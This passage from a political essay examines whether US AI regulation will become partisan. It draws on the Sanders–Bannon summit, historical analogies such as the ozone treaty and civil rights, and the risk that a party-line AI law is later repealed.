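Sanders and Bannon agreed about the power of technology companies but disagreed about what to do. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party (Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He also thought Congress would be too slow and the president should act alone (Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*). The bill Sanders introduced eight days later took his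 own approach, and his partner in the House was a Democrat.

A coalition like this is better at blocking proposals than at writing laws. Its members could all oppose the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws for different reasons, but they would have to agree about China to support a treaty. Another reader of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* suggested that AI might eventually divide nationalists from internationalists rather than left from right. Sanders and Bannon already disagree in roughly that way.

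The assembly may still have helped by making it harder for voters to guess a person's party from their view of AI. If both Sanders and Bannon want limits, a Republican can support limits without feeling like a Democrat. Nobody has measured whether it had that effect.

### Is partisanship inevitable?

Some people who want AI regulation think all of these efforts will fail once the issue becomes important enough. America has only two major parties, and each needs reasons for voters to reject the other. Candidates must also win primaries, where the most committed supporters have great influence. On this view, activists can delay a partisan split by keeping AI out of the news, but whom they ally with and how politely they argue make little difference.

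The pressure on issues to divide the parties is real, but it doesn't always succeed. Americans argued about the ozone layer in the 1980s and still ratified a treaty unanimously. Hostility to China's government is prominent in American politics, yet it has support in both parties. South Korean politics is also dominated by two large parties, but Pew found no significant gap over climate change there. In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, political messages about AI brought opposing sides slightly closer. This counts against the idea that attention alone divides people, although the messages came from an imaginary politician with no party.

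The size of a partisan gap matters as well as its existence. Many politicians can still find voters in their own party who would support a compromise when the gap is 15 points, but very few can when it is 50.

### The case for an open fight

Another objection is that avoiding partisanship is the wrong aim. AI policy will help decide who holds power over workers, companies and armies, and democracies settle such questions through elections. In 1950 a committee of the American Political Science Association complained that the Democrats and Republicans were too alike to give voters a real choice. Its chairman, E. E. Schattschneider, argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the result of a political conflict depends on how many people join it, so the weaker side needs to bring in the public, while the stronger side usually wants to keep the conflict private.

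Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) supports this with cases from Europe and Japan. He found that managers usually got their way on corporate takeover rules when voters weren't paying attention, because politicians relied on the managers' expertise. AI companies have an even greater advantage in expertise. A quiet negotiation over frontier models would probably include the companies' lobbyists and leave out most of the people who fear for their jobs.

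Agreement between parties can also keep an injustice in place. For decades before 1964, leaders of both parties often avoided the issue of civil rights to hold their coalitions together, and segregation survived. Only a loud public conflict changed that, although the Civil Rights Act passed with votes from both parties.

A party that passes a law alone risks seeing it repealed when the other party takes power. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes. In 2025 Republicans repealed much of its support for clean energy in Trump's tax and spending bill, from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium.

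Whether a party-line law is worth the risk of repeal depends on what the law does. Suppose a compromise would cut the yearly risk of an AI disaster by 20% and last, while a stricter party-line law would cut it by 50% but be in force only half the time. The stricter law would cut the risk by 25% on average, which is more than the compromise would. Averaging over the years works reasonably well for rules on testing or disclosure, which do some good in any year they apply. It works badly for a ban on superintelligence, because a developer could build a superintelligent system in the first year after repeal. Supporters of a ban therefore need backing from both parties more than supporters of other policies do.

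But open conflict doesn't have to follow party lines. The local votes on data centres were public and often angry, and they let people oppose a powerful industry without choosing between Democrats and Republicans. That is much harder in Congress, where the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills get a vote.
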